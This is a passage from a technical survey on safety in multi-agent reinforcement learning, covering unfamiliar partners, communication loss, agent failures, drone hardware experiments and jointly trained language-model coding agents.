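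An agent can predict its partner's behaviour only if its observations contain some information about that partner. A driver at the blind junction has no such information before entering, so the only direct evidence of the other driver's habits is whether the two collide when the first driver enters.

A partner may also have unknown physical limits. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a robot that must carry an object with a partner whose joints or movements are restricted, for example by a fault. The robot first watches the partner carry an object with another robot. It then scores each limit on a list of possible ones by how well it explains both robots' actions, because the other robot may be compensating for the partner's limit. It then plans a new task using only motions it believes the partner can perform.

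After watching eight demonstrations, the helper succeeded on new tasks with obstacles in 92.6% of trials with a simulated rod, 85.2% with two fixed robot arms and 63.0% with two mobile ones. A planner that knew the true limits succeeded in 96.3%, 88.9% and 70.4%, and one that ignored them succeeded in 51.9%, 0% and 25.9%. These percentages match counts out of 27, so the helper would have trailed the planner that knew the limits by only one or two trials in each setting.

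Ye and colleagues assume that the helper sees the full state, knows how the partner chooses actions, and has the true limit on its list of candidates. An unlisted limit is more serious than an unlisted type in the Seldonian test, because the helper plans directly with the inferred limit and has no separate check based on measured results. If a partner brakes less strongly than every candidate on the list, the helper will overestimate the partner's braking.

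### Cross-play and human tests that measure safety

Most of these studies measure how well the agents do the task:

| Method | Partners in the test | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Seldonian ad hoc teamwork | The teammates in the records | Whether the chosen policy met a minimum agreement or reward |
| MATE | Agents from other training runs | Reward |
| State blocking | Agents from other runs and other methods, and 40 people | Reward, collisions per delivery, participants' ratings |
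| PIP | Policies and bots excluded from training, and 66 people | Reward, participants' rankings and ratings |
| Watch, Infer, Coordinate | Robots with physical limits that the helper has to infer | Task success and efficiency |

Only the Seldonian study imposes a constraint, and its teammates are the ones in its data. Cross-play tests of constrained policies seem to be rare. The experiments on MACPO, Def-MARL, separate shields and GCBF+ tested agents with their own team or with copies of themselves, so they did not measure how often agents from different training runs violate constraints when working together.

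The human study by Kang and colleagues comes closest to a safety test with teammates never met in training. Each of the 40 participants played 35 one-minute episodes of Overcooked, covering seven methods and five kitchens, without knowing which method controlled the other cook. State blocking had the fewest collisions per delivery, where a collision was an attempt to move that the other cook blocked.

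This measure mixes safety with productivity. Teams with state blocking averaged 2.9 deliveries per episode, and teams with IPPO averaged 1.2. If both had three collisions per episode, state blocking would score about 1.0 collisions per delivery and IPPO 2.5. A safety budget would normally limit collisions per minute or per episode, and the reported ratio does not show whether state blocking reduced either rate. Collisions in the game cause no damage, and no method in the comparison had a collision budget. The participants and the agents therefore had little reason to avoid collisions except to save time.

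### Many partners or the worst possible one

To make a constraint hold with unfamiliar partners, a developer can train for a range of partners or design for the worst one. At the junction, a driver who enters with probability $p$ collides with a partner who enters with probability $q$ in $0.25\,pq$ of rounds. If the driver trains half the time with a partner who always waits and half the time with one who always enters, the average collision rate is $0.125p$, so the budget of 0.01 allows $p$ to be at most 0.08. To stay within the budget with every partner, the developer must assume $q = 1$, which lowers the limit on $p$ to 0.04.

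| How the driver was designed | Its entries per round | Collisions, partner enters one time in five | Collisions, partner always enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a copy of itself, $p = 0.2$ | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Trained with two kinds of partner, $p = 0.08$ | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Designed for the worst partner, $p = 0.04$ | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

Training with two kinds of partner lowers the risk, but the driver still collides twice as often as the budget allows when its partner always enters. The budget limits the average collision rate across both partners, and safe rounds with the partner who always waits lower that average. The size of the excess also depends on how often each partner appears in training. If only one partner in ten always entered, the budget would permit $p = 0.4$, and the driver would collide with such a partner in 10% of rounds.

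The worst-case design meets its average constraint with any partner, as long as cars arrive as often as before. But this makes it enter only a fifth as often as the driver trained with a copy of itself, even when the partner never enters and the road is free.

Allowing for everything a partner might do can greatly restrict a robot's movement too. A robot that has lost sight of its partner could treat every cell the partner might have reached as occupied. If the partner can move one cell per step in any of four directions on an open grid, the robot must avoid 25 cells after three steps and 61 after five. PIP's predictions give the robot more room to move, but they may be wrong for an unusual partner. If a neighbour may not have a barrier function, a robot has to maintain the whole safe distance by itself.

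A developer can combine the two approaches by starting with the worst-case policy and relaxing it as evidence accumulates. The driver starts with a limit of $p = 0.04$ and could raise $p$ to 0.2 after 29 entries without a collision, which would show with 95% confidence that its partner enters no more than one time in five. At 0.02 entries per round, this takes about 1,450 rounds. The driver also has to return to $p = 0.04$ whenever a different partner might have taken over, because the collision-free record is evidence only about the previous partner.

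## Lost messages, failed agents and changed team size

A team that keeps its original policies can still break its constraint when a radio fails or a robot breaks down. Each fault changes what a local policy receives:

- When a message fails to arrive, the policy gets zeros, an old value or nothing in its place. The sender is still there and still moving.
- When a teammate breaks down, its messages usually stop too. It may disappear from the scene, block the way or keep rolling.
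- When the team grows or shrinks, the policy receives more or fewer entries than it did in training, even if every entry is accurate.

A receiver may be unable to tell a lost message from a failed agent. Suppose driver 1 is meant to announce its arrival at the blind junction by radio. If the other driver hears nothing, the road may be empty, the message may have been lost, or driver 1 may be about to enter with a broken radio.

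### Training with missing messages

An early remedy was to remove messages at random during training. *Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) sets each teammate's whole message to zero with a fixed probability, but never removes an agent's own observation. Because more messages arrive at execution than in training, the method then scales down the weights the network applies to them.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of lost messages in a pursuit game, in which six or eight agents surround two targets on a grid and send each other everything they observe. They trained the agents with working links, then broke half or all of them. With half the links broken, agents trained with message dropout caught more targets than agents trained with every message or with none. Agents trained without messages did best when all the links were broken. The test counted captures and did not measure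 safety.

The zeros may be ambiguous, as they are on Co2PO's blackboard. If they also mark empty grid cells, an agent cannot tell a broken link from a message sent by a teammate that sees nothing. An extra input recording whether the message arrived would remove the ambiguity.

Even with that input, a policy that meets a constraint during dropout training can violate it if more messages go missing at execution. Suppose driver 1 reports in every round whether it has arrived, and driver 2 knows when a report is missing. Driver 2 enters with probability $r$ if it arrives and receives no report. If a share $q$ of reports goes missing, the collision rate is $0.25\,q\,r$. Training with $q = 0.1$ and a budget of 0.01 allows $r = 0.4$. If half the reports then go missing at execution, the collision rate is 0.05, five times the budget.

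### Falling back on earlier plans

In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, Koirala and Campbell (2026) studied robots that continue with an earlier plan when no messages arrive, and can adjust it using their own latest observations. Each robot observes its own goal and motion, and the position and velocity of its nearest neighbour. It learns about the other robots only from their messages. At every step, a network produces a short sequence of actions. The robot carries out the first and uses the rest as a starting point for the next plan.

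The network learned by imitating a controller that sees every robot. Its training included neither a collision budget nor any missing messages.

Koirala and Campbell switched communication off for a set share of time steps. In their example runs, the robots still reached their goals without collisions when 75% of the steps had no communication. At 95%, only one of the four robots completed the task. Over 50 random runs per condition, the success rate fell gradually as more steps went without messages. Success means reaching the goal without a collision, and they did not report a separate collision rate for partial communication loss.

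Collision rates are available for uninterrupted communication and for a version of the method with no communication at all:

| Team | Success, with messages | Collisions, with messages | Success, no messages | Collisions, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 robots | 97% | 3% | 31% | 69% |
| 4 robots, 2 of which ignore the others | 80% | 19% | 36% | 64% |
| 8 robots | 92% | 6% | 52% | 47% |
| 8 robots, 2 of which ignore the others | 79% | 19% | 48% | 50% |

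The success and collision rates add up to at least 98% in every row, so nearly every failure was a collision. The failures under partial loss may also have been mostly collisions, although a robot following an old plan could instead run out of time.

With four robots, a simpler imitation policy that never used messages had a collision rate of 38%, compared with 69% for the new method without messages. As in the pursuit game, agents designed to communicate may do worse without any messages than agents designed not to use them.

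The share of steps without messages also doesn't show how long each interruption lasts. If each step fails independently, interruptions last 4 steps on average when 75% of steps fail and 20 steps when 95% fail. A single interruption covering 75% of a 100-step run lasts 75 steps, and by the end of it the earlier plan is of little use.

### Total correlation

How much a team loses when communication stops depends on how closely its members coordinate. Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Planning Not to Talk*, measure this with total correlation. Let $X^i$ be the path of agent $i$, meaning its whole sequence of states and actions, and let $X$ be the paths of all the agents together. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain a path is. The total correlation is

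$$C = \sum_i H(X^i) - H(X).$$

It is zero if the agents' paths are independent, and it grows as one agent's path reveals more about another's.

Karabag and colleagues also give the agents a way to act during a silence, called imaginary play:

1. Each agent starts from the last states its teammates reported.
2. It uses a model of the environment to simulate where its teammates have gone since.
3. It draws a joint action from the team's policy, as if the simulated teammates were real, and carries out its own part.
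4. When communication returns, it replaces the simulated states with the true ones.

Let $v_{\text{full}}$ be the probability that the team reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state when communication works, and $v_{\text{img}}$ the same probability under imaginary play. Karabag and colleagues prove that

$$v_{\text{img}} \ge v_{\text{full}} - \sqrt{1 - e^{-C}}.$$

This holds even if the agents' actions affect when communication fails, for instance if they move to opposite sides of a mountain. If communication fails independently at each step with probability $q$ and the agents reconnect in between, $qC$ replaces $C$ in the bound.

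At the junction with a working radio, four outcomes are equally likely: no car arrives, only driver 1 arrives and enters, only driver 2 arrives and enters, or both arrive and driver 2 waits. The entropies are 0.693 for driver 1, 1.040 for driver 2 and 1.386 for both together, so $C = 0.347$. Under the bound, the probability of a safe round falls by at most 0.54 when the radio fails.

The actual loss is smaller. Under imaginary play, driver 2 tosses a coin to decide whether to imagine a car on the other road. When both cars arrive, driver 2 wrongly enters half the time, so they collide in 12.5% of rounds. If the radio drops only one message in ten, they collide in 1.25% of rounds. This is half the rate for a driver 2 that assumes the other road is empty when it receives no message, but still above the 1% budget.

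The bound is therefore too loose for most safety budgets. To guarantee that a silence adds at most one percentage point of risk, $C$ would have to be about 0.0001. A fixed right of way, like the one separate shields provide, gives $C = 0$ because neither driver's behaviour depends on the other's.

Karabag and colleagues also use total correlation to choose policies. In their example, two robots must cross mountains through either of two valleys. The policy with the highest success rate under full communication sends both through the lower valley, where they take turns. It succeeds with probability 0.99 when they can communicate and 0.82 when they cannot. A policy that also keeps total correlation low sends them through different valleys and succeeds with probability 0.97 in both cases. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the second policy's total correlation, which is one fifth of the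 first policy's in the abstract but three orders of magnitude lower in the results section.

These probabilities measure safety and task completion together. The upper valley passes a lake that the robots must not fall into, so the second policy may have fewer collisions but more falls. The theory can bound safety separately, because the same argument limits how much the probability of any event can change, including entering an unsafe state. It requires an accurate model and assumes that one agent's actions do not affect how another moves, which would be false if a robot could push or block its teammate.

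### Drones that fail during a mission

A failed teammate leaves its share of the work to the others. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, simulated teams of one to eight drones collecting data from up to 36 sensors on the ground. Each drone observes the positions of the nearest unread sensors and of up to seven other drones. After every time step, each drone fails permanently with probability $p$, except that one drone always survives.

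Lamenza and colleagues trained one policy with teams of different sizes and another with teams of exactly five. Neither policy's training included failures. The researchers then tested both policies on teams that started with five drones, raising $p$ from 0 to 1. The success rate fell sharply for the policy trained only with teams of five but stayed high for the one trained with different team sizes. At $p = 1$, four drones disappear after the first step, so the remaining drone has to work alone, as some drones did throughout training with variable team sizes.

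Small teams need extra weight in that training, because a step with eight drones produces eight times as much experience as a step with one. Lamenza and colleagues therefore choose each team size with probability inversely proportional to that size, so a single drone appears in about 37% of missions and a team of eight in about 5%. Compared with choosing all sizes equally often, this raised the success rate of single drones by 9.7 percentage points.

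Adding failures to the training made little difference. The table gives the share of missions in which the drones read every sensor in time:

| Failure probability in training | No failures in test | $p = 0.0005$ in test | $p = 0.002$ in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.66% |
| 0.0005 | 99.09% | 99.09% | 98.92% |
| 0.002 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.60% |

Each row comes from a single training run, so the lower rates in the middle row may be due to chance. The test may also have been easy. The policy trained without failures averaged 31 seconds per mission, so if each step lasts one second, a team of five would lose a drone in only about 27% of missions at $p = 0.002$.

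None of these results measures safety. The reward counts sensors read and penalises delay but not collisions. A failed drone also disappears at once, and the remaining drones' observations immediately leave it out. This assumes that the remaining drones can be told which ones have failed and that the failed ones are no longer in the way. A drone that loses its radio but keeps flying would violate both assumptions. Safety cost has to be measured separately from task performance, because Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that errors in a few agents' inputs can raise safety cost while reward stays normal.

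### Networks that accept any number of neighbours

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so a developer has to reserve a place for every possible teammate and fill the empty places with an arbitrary value. Lamenza and colleagues use attention instead, combined with a mask that tells the network which entries to ignore. In a typical attention layer, the network computes a vector $z_j$ and a score $\alpha_j$ for each neighbour $j$, then combines them:

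$$m = \sum_j w_j z_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\alpha_j}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_k}}.$$

The result $m$ has the same length for two neighbours as for 20, and the order of the neighbours does not affect it. A graph network can compute $m$ for every agent, over links like those in GCBF+.

The formula accepts any number of neighbours, but how the policy responds to the result depends on its training. The weights always add up to 1, so $m$ is a weighted average. Ten identical neighbours therefore give the same $m$ as one, although ten robots leave much less room to escape. A dangerous neighbour can also have less influence in a crowd. If its score is 3 higher than that of each harmless neighbour, its weight falls from 95% with one harmless neighbour to 50% with 20. A policy trained in small groups may then not react strongly enough.

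Lamenza and colleagues changed how many neighbours a trained drone policy could observe, and found that observing more did not always help. With three drones, the average mission took 84.5 seconds when each drone could observe both others and 47.0 seconds when it could observe only the nearest. Teams of nine or more were faster when each drone could observe up to seven neighbours than when it could observe one.

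### SS-MARL, from 3 agents to 96

*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) describes SS-MARL, which combines a graph network with a constraint on collisions. Its training uses a version of MACPO's update that handles several costs per agent. If an update exceeds more than one cost budget, the recovery step gives the most weight to the largest excess. The paper's appendix repeats MACPO's bound on cost, so the bound has the same gap concerning costs caused by other agents.

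The agents navigate to their own goals while avoiding obstacles and each other, and exchange messages within a fixed radius during execution. Each agent is allowed one collision per episode. For teams of three, six and nine agents, each trained at the size at which it was tested, the reported collision counts were 2.06, 4.11 and 7.00. These appear to be team totals, which would mean 0.69 to 0.78 collisions per agent, within the limit. On the same basis, a version of MACPO with memory and access to global information had 2.6 to 4.2 collisions per agent when its agents shared one policy.

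Du and colleagues then ran the policy trained with three agents in teams of up to 96 without retraining. The success rate stayed above 90%, and each agent averaged fewer than five collisions per episode. Unlike the drone study, this test measured the constraint, but an average below five does not show that the team met a budget of one. The episodes were twice as long as in training, but the result would not show that the team met even a doubled budget of two.

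The policy may have worked as well as before and still exceeded the budget. The area grows in proportion to the number of agents, as in the Def-MARL test with 512 robots, so crowding hardly changes. But the sides of the area grow from 4 to 22.6 units. If goals lie anywhere within it, the average journey becomes about 5.7 times as long, and an agent meets more of the others in the same proportion. At the same risk per unit of distance, 0.69 collisions per agent would become 3.9. A budget per episode therefore becomes stricter as journeys get longer, so a developer comparing team sizes should also report collisions per unit of distance or time.

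### When the fallback is unsafe

An agent that no longer receives the information its policy needs can switch to a fallback action, often stopping. At the junction, this works if driver 1 reports both its presence and its absence, and driver 2 enters only after hearing that the other road is empty. A missing report makes driver 2 wait. If one report in ten goes missing, the drivers never collide, and traffic falls only from 0.75 to 0.725 cars per round. If driver 1's radio breaks down completely, driver 2 waits forever, even when the other road is empty.

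Stopping is less safe for a vehicle that is already moving. If two vehicles with equal brakes travel at 1 m/s and the second reacts one second after the first, they need a gap of at least 1 m. When the leader stops because communication has failed, it cannot warn the follower. The follower has to detect the braking with its own sensors, so it may react more slowly than it would with a warning. A stopped robot can also block a narrow passage, and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air.

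Robots can instead move away from each other. In *MARLAS*, Pan, Manjanna and Hsieh (2022) trained a team of robots to collect environmental measurements. Each robot estimates where its teammates are when they are out of contact. If another robot comes within two grid cells, a fixed rule replaces the learned action with a move away from it. The rule needs no messages, but the robot must be able to detect the other one, and a robot between two others may have nowhere to go. Pan and colleagues claim that their method is robust to communication and robot failures, but their main measures are reward, how evenly the robots share the work and how much their paths overlap, none of which counts collisions.

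The right fallback also depends on when the fault occurs. A car that loses contact before entering a junction should wait, while one that loses contact in the middle should drive out of it. A shield could enforce this if its model included lost messages and failed teammates. It would then permit an action only if the agent could stay safe even if the next message were lost.

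## Drone experiments and the step from simulator to hardware

A shield can allow for lost messages only if its model includes them, and a learned policy can prepare only for conditions that occurred in its simulator. Physical robots add conditions that models and simulators often leave out. Garg and colleagues describe the motion of robot $i$ in general form as

$$\dot x_i = F\big(x_i,\; u_i,\; d_i,\; \nu_{ij}(x_j)\big).$$

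Here $x_i$ is the robot's state and $u_i$ is its command. The term $d_i$ represents disturbances and anything else the model omits, and $\nu_{ij}$ represents the physical influence of other robots. The GCBF+ equations contain only the first two terms. Guo and colleagues' safety theorem likewise assumes that each robot's command affects only its own motion.

On real robots, the last two terms include several effects:

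- *Delay.* A robot has to measure positions, compute a command, transmit it and change its motor speeds. By the time it responds, the other robots have moved.
- *Sensor noise.* Small errors in position can become large errors in speed. If a robot calculates a neighbour's speed from two positions taken 20 ms apart, an error of 1 cm in one of them changes the result by 0.5 m/s.
- *Position estimates.* An estimate can also be wrong by a steady amount. If two robots are each 5 cm closer to the other than they calculate, the gap between them is 10 cm smaller than it appears.
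- *Actuator limits.* A drone's thrust falls as its battery runs down, so it may brake less strongly at the end of a flight than at the start.
- *Airflow.* Rotors push air downwards, and a drone that passes underneath another can sink. A simulator that moves each drone by its own command alone doesn't reproduce this.

### How delay uses up a safety margin

Suppose two robots approach each other at 0.5 m/s each, or 1 m/s in total. If 100 ms pass between a measurement and the robots' response to it, the gap shrinks by

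$$1 \text{ m/s} \times 0.1 \text{ s} = 0.1 \text{ m}$$

before either robot begins to brake. Braking and position errors use up more space. For a closing speed $v$, a delay $\tau$, a deceleration $a$ for each robot and a position error of up to $e$ for each, the robots must start to react at a distance of

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{4a} + 2e$$

outside the minimum separation. With $a = 1$ m/s² and $e = 2$ cm, this is 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.39 m. A simulator without delay or position errors requires only the 0.25 m for braking. A policy that learned to brake at the last safe moment there could end up 14 cm too close on real robots.

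Delay does the most harm to controllers that slow the robots only when they are close to each other. The two-robot safety filter from the section on control barrier functions permits a closing speed of $\alpha(d^2 - D^2)/(2d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the robots and $D$ is the minimum allowed. Let $D = 1$ m and let the robots start 1.1 m apart. With $\alpha = 10$ per second, the filter lets them approach at 0.95 m/s. If they approach at that speed using measurements that are 100 ms old, they come within about 0.95 m of each other before they retreat. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the filter allows only 0.095 m/s at the same starting distance, so the robots move about 1 cm closer during the delay and never reach the minimum.

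A simulation without delay may not reveal this difference. Zhang and colleagues found that performance in the GCBF+ simulations changed little for $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 10.

### Def-MARL on real drones

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on Crazyflie 2.1 drones, which are small quadcopters. Def-MARL chooses its level of caution from local safety predictions. They compared it with model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead and was also a baseline for GCBF+. They did not fly any other reinforcement learning method, because Def-MARL had already outperformed the others in simulation. The flights therefore do not show how well other methods, such as MAPPO-Lagrangian, keep a constraint on hardware.

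The first task was a physical version of Corridor, with three drones and a gap too narrow for two to fly through side by side. Each controller flew the drones from 16 random starting conditions. A run counted as a success if the drones covered all the goals and stayed safe throughout.

| Controller | Each drone had its own goal | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | No | 100% |
| Centralised MPC | No | 0% |
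| Centralised MPC, easier version | Yes | 87.5% |
| Decentralised MPC | Yes | 62.5% |

The centralised controller failed because it got stuck. The task cost adds up the distance from each goal to the nearest drone, so the controller could reduce it by sending only the closest drone through the gap, and it left the other two behind. When Zhang and colleagues assigned a goal to each drone, the controller succeeded in 14 of 16 runs. In the other two runs, a drone still got stuck behind the corridor.

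The decentralised controller had safety failures. It assumed that neighbours would keep their current velocity, which was sometimes wrong, as in the GCBF+ tests. Once drones had come too close, the planning problem had no solution and they could not reach their goals. None of them touched, however, because Zhang and colleagues had set a safety radius larger than the drones. A "collision" in these results means drones entered each other's safety radius.

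Sixteen successes in 16 runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 17% at 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for clean tests. The lead over decentralised MPC is probably real, since two equally good controllers would differ by six or more runs in only about 2% of such experiments. The lead over centralised MPC with assigned goals is only two runs, which could easily be due to chance.

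We also cannot tell from the flights whether Def-MARL became less safe on hardware. In simulation, about 2% of robots on the Corridor task became unsafe, which corresponds to between 2% and 6% of runs. If the real drones failed at the same rate, the chance of 16 clean runs would be between 36% and 71%, and at twice that rate it would be between 12% and 51%. Few studies seem to count the same violations in simulation and on hardware from matching starting positions.

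Zhang and colleagues then flew all seven of their drones in the same space. All nine runs succeeded despite the crowding, though a result from so few runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

In the second task, Inspect, two drones had to keep a third drone in view as it flew a figure of eight around obstacles, while staying out of a zone around the third drone. Each controller again started from 16 different conditions. The safety rate here is the share of runs in which every drone stayed safe.

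| Controller | Safety rate | Average time steps with the target out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 100% | 85.5 |
| Centralised MPC | 100% | 206 |
| Decentralised MPC | 43.75% | 251 |

The Def-MARL drones learned to wait on opposite sides of an obstacle and take turns watching the target. Centralised MPC matched their safety rate but left one of its two drones stationary, which made collisions easier to avoid. Under decentralised MPC, both drones chased the target, and nine of the 16 runs were unsafe.

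### One laptop for all the drones

A laptop ran the policies of all the drones in a single program, 50 times a second, and sent each drone a target position, velocity and acceleration by radio. The drone's own processor adjusted the motors to follow these targets. Lighthouse, a tracking system with four base stations around the flight area, supplied the positions, so the drones did not find their neighbours themselves. To simulate distributed execution, the program gave each policy only the information its drone would have had locally.

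Zhang and colleagues used the same arrangement for GCBF+. They had trained the policy on a simple model in which a command sets a drone's acceleration directly. The drones' software also needed target positions and velocities, so the laptop calculated the simple model's position and velocity 50 ms ahead and sent those as targets. The onboard controller then made the real drone follow the simulated one. Any safety learned in simulation depends on how closely the drone follows its targets, but neither hardware description gives the tracking error or the total delay.

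The flights tested some parts of decentralised execution and left out others:

| Part of execution | What happened in the flights | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Motion, motors and airflow | Real drones flew close together | Yes |
| Decisions from local information | Each policy received only local inputs | Yes |
| Finding one's own position | External base stations were always available | Only with that equipment |
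| Detecting neighbours and obstacles | The laptop used tracked positions | No |
| Messages between drones | All the policies ran in one program | No |
| Onboard computation | The laptop calculated every policy's action | No |
| Separate clocks | One program updated every drone | No |

A shared program matters most when drones have to agree on an order. The Def-MARL drones learned to cross the corridor one at a time. Suppose their rule is that the nearer drone goes first, and that drone 1 is 1.00 m from the entrance and drone 2 is 1.02 m away. If both policies use the same set of positions, they give the same order, even if the positions are slightly wrong. If each drone located the other with its own sensors, a 5 cm error could make drone 2 calculate that it was nearer, and both drones would enter. Running the shared program on one laptop made this kind of disagreement much less likely.

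It also removed most of the faults that can affect communication between robots. The radio link from the laptop could still lose a command, but no drone depended on a radio message from another drone.

### Flights with GCBF+

In the main GCBF+ flights, Zhang and colleagues arranged six drones in a circle and had each swap places with the one opposite. The drones completed 32 trials without a collision, but the true rate of unsafe runs could still be about 9%. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the smallest distance between drones in each trial. These distances are more informative than the collision count because they show how much of the safety margin remained.

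Six drones succeeded in all eight runs with large fixed obstacles in the way. The drones carried no distance sensors, so the program used their positions to calculate what such sensors would have measured. The flights did not test the policy with the errors a real sensor could make, such as missing a thin obstacle or returning a false reading.

In another flight, a person moved an extra drone around on a tripod, and the other drones avoided it without being given its path in advance. The extra drone was the same size as the others and could move as fast. GCBF+ relies on neighbours that follow the same policy, so this is a useful test of a neighbour that does not. However, Zhang and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated the test. In a further demonstration, four drones landed safely on wheeled robots driving in a circle.

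These flights used at most eight drones, so they did not test the crowds of hundreds of robots or more in which GCBF+ had its clearest safety failures in simulation. Guo and colleagues did not fly their manifold controller. Their CrazyFlie task is a simulation, though it models the drone in more detail, using 12 numbers for position, orientation and their rates of change.

### The Robotarium's own safety layer

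Torbati, Lohiya and colleagues (2023) argue in *MARBLER* that most software for training and evaluating teams focuses on virtual agents and ignores the characteristics of real robots. Their platform connects standard training software to the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that researchers can use over the internet, so other groups can test their policies on the same machines.

The Robotarium protects its robots with a filter based on control barrier functions. According to *The Robotarium* (2016), the filter guarantees that robots do not collide and changes users' commands only when a collision is imminent. It combines the constraints for every pair of robots and for the edges of the workspace, so it needs the positions of the whole team. The safety of the experiment therefore depends on a central component, even if each robot's policy uses only local information.

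A collision count from the Robotarium therefore measures the policy and the filter together. A policy that never steers robots towards each other and one that does in every run should both have zero collisions. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to record how often the filter changed a command and by how much. The less safe policy may also complete fewer tasks, because robots that the filter keeps stopping can block each other.

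The filter's guarantee depends on its model too. Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt (2019) explain in *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* that existing barrier functions did not account for disturbances such as wheel slip and lost data packets in a way that could be computed in real time. Garg and colleagues list shielding as the only approach in their overview whose guarantees hold in practice as well as in theory. They add that it requires a known model of the motion, but wheel slip violates that condition.

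Emam and colleagues' solution is a robust barrier function, which must satisfy the safety inequality under every disturbance in an assumed range. For the two robots with $D = 1$ m and $\alpha = 1$, suppose slipping can add up to 0.1 m/s to the closing speed. The robust condition on the commanded speeds is then

$$v_1 + v_2 + 0.1 \le \frac{\alpha h}{2d}.$$

At a distance of 2 m, the permitted total falls from 0.75 to 0.65 m/s. Without the extra term, a constant slip of 0.1 m/s could bring the robots to within about 0.9 m of each other. With the term, they stay at least 1 m apart. If the wheels grip perfectly, they stop about 1.1 m apart, which is 10 cm farther than necessary. Emam and colleagues report that the robust version was effective in a long-term experiment in the Robotarium, but it cannot guarantee safety if the real disturbance exceeds the assumed range.

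### Varied physics or a robust margin

Domain randomisation, another way to prepare for hardware, varies simulator properties such as mass, motor strength, sensor noise and delay from run to run during training, so that the policy doesn't depend on one set of values. This is often reasonable for task performance, but a policy can satisfy a constraint on average and still violate it under rare conditions, just as it can with rare partners.

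Suppose the delay is 20 ms in 99% of training runs and 100 ms in the other 1%. The robots close at 1 m/s and make one approach per run, and the budget allows a violation in 1% of runs. Larger margins mean longer detours, so training favours the smallest margin that meets the budget. That is a margin of 2 cm for delay, which covers the 20 ms runs and leaves violations only in the 100 ms runs. But a real team does not draw a new delay for every run. If its delay is always 100 ms, the robots come 8 cm too close on every approach.

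| Design | Margin for delay | Real delay 20 ms | Real delay 100 ms | Real delay 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied delay, 1% budget | 2 cm | Safe | 8 cm too close | 13 cm too close |
| Robust margin for up to 100 ms | 10 cm | Safe | Safe | 5 cm too close |

Including long delays more often in training would help. If they occurred in one run in ten, the policy could use the 2 cm margin in at most 10% of approaches. A team with a constant delay of 100 ms would then violate the constraint in 10% of runs, still ten times the budget. A policy with memory could do better if it learned to estimate the delay from how the robot responds to its first commands.

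Task success would not reveal the problem, because robots that come 8 cm too close may still reach their goals if the minimum separation includes a generous safety radius, and they do so faster than robots with the larger margin. A developer comparing the two designs should report the violation rate and the smallest separation separately for each physical setting. The developer could then measure the delay on the real robots to see which results apply.

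To reserve 10 cm for delay, a developer has to increase the safety radius itself. Raising Def-MARL's margin $\xi$ makes the robots accept less predicted risk but does not require them to keep further apart, because every safe separation satisfies even the strictest setting, $\xi = 0.5$.

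## Language-model agents that meet other developers' agents

Agents built on language models usually observe each other only through text, whereas robots from different developers can at least measure each other's position and speed. A language-model agent reads messages, documents and the output of its tools, and writes replies that can include commands, such as running a program or making a payment. Its developer can train and test it alongside other agents with complete logs from all of them, but after release it may have to work or trade with agents that the developer has never seen.

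### Training two language models as a team

The cooperative model from robotics also fits language models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat a team of them as a Dec-POMDP. An agent's observation is its prompt, its action is a complete written reply, and its history is its own conversation so far. All the agents share one reward. The training algorithm, MAGRPO (multi-agent group relative policy optimisation), needs no critic:

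1. Each model writes a group of $G$ replies to its own prompt, and the program combines them into $G$ joint answers.
2. A set of rules or a separate model scores each joint answer.
3. The program subtracts the group's average return from the return $R^{(g)}$ of each joint answer, which gives its advantage:

$$\hat A^{(g)} = R^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R^{(k)}.$$

4. Each model makes its own reply more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

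If four joint answers earn 1, 2, 2 and 3, their advantages are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Both models in a pair receive the same advantage, even if only one of them made a mistake. The pooled information here is the shared reward, which the models do not need at execution.

In the coding tests, one model writes a helper function and the other writes the main function that should use it. The table gives the share of unit tests that the combined code passed. CoopHumanEval contains problems that divide well between two programmers.

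| Who writes the code | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Two models without joint training or communication | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| The same models after one round of discussion | 41.2% | 41.9% |
| The same models, with the main one reading the helper's code first | 56.4% | 55.2% |
| Two models trained with MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Two models trained with MAGRPO, several turns with error reports | 68.4% | 75.0% |
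| One larger model | 64.8% | 63.4% |

Discussion hardly helped the untrained pair. Liu and colleagues explain that each model adapts to the other's last answer, so the two revisions may no longer match. Joint training raised the result on CoopHumanEval by 31 percentage points without communication between the models. The main model had learned to write code that relies on its partner's helper function behaving in a certain way. A helper from another training run might not behave that way, and the main experiments do not test such a pairing.

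They do not measure safety either. The coding reward covers structure, syntax, passed tests and use of the helper function, with no safety cost or budget. Liu and colleagues also set the usual penalty for moving away from the original model to zero, to let the models change more. Nothing in the training objective therefore preserves any earlier safety training, so a developer would have to test the models' safety again afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) uses a joint reward for quality, speed and low coordination cost. Rewarding low coordination cost could discourage an agent from asking its partner to confirm something.

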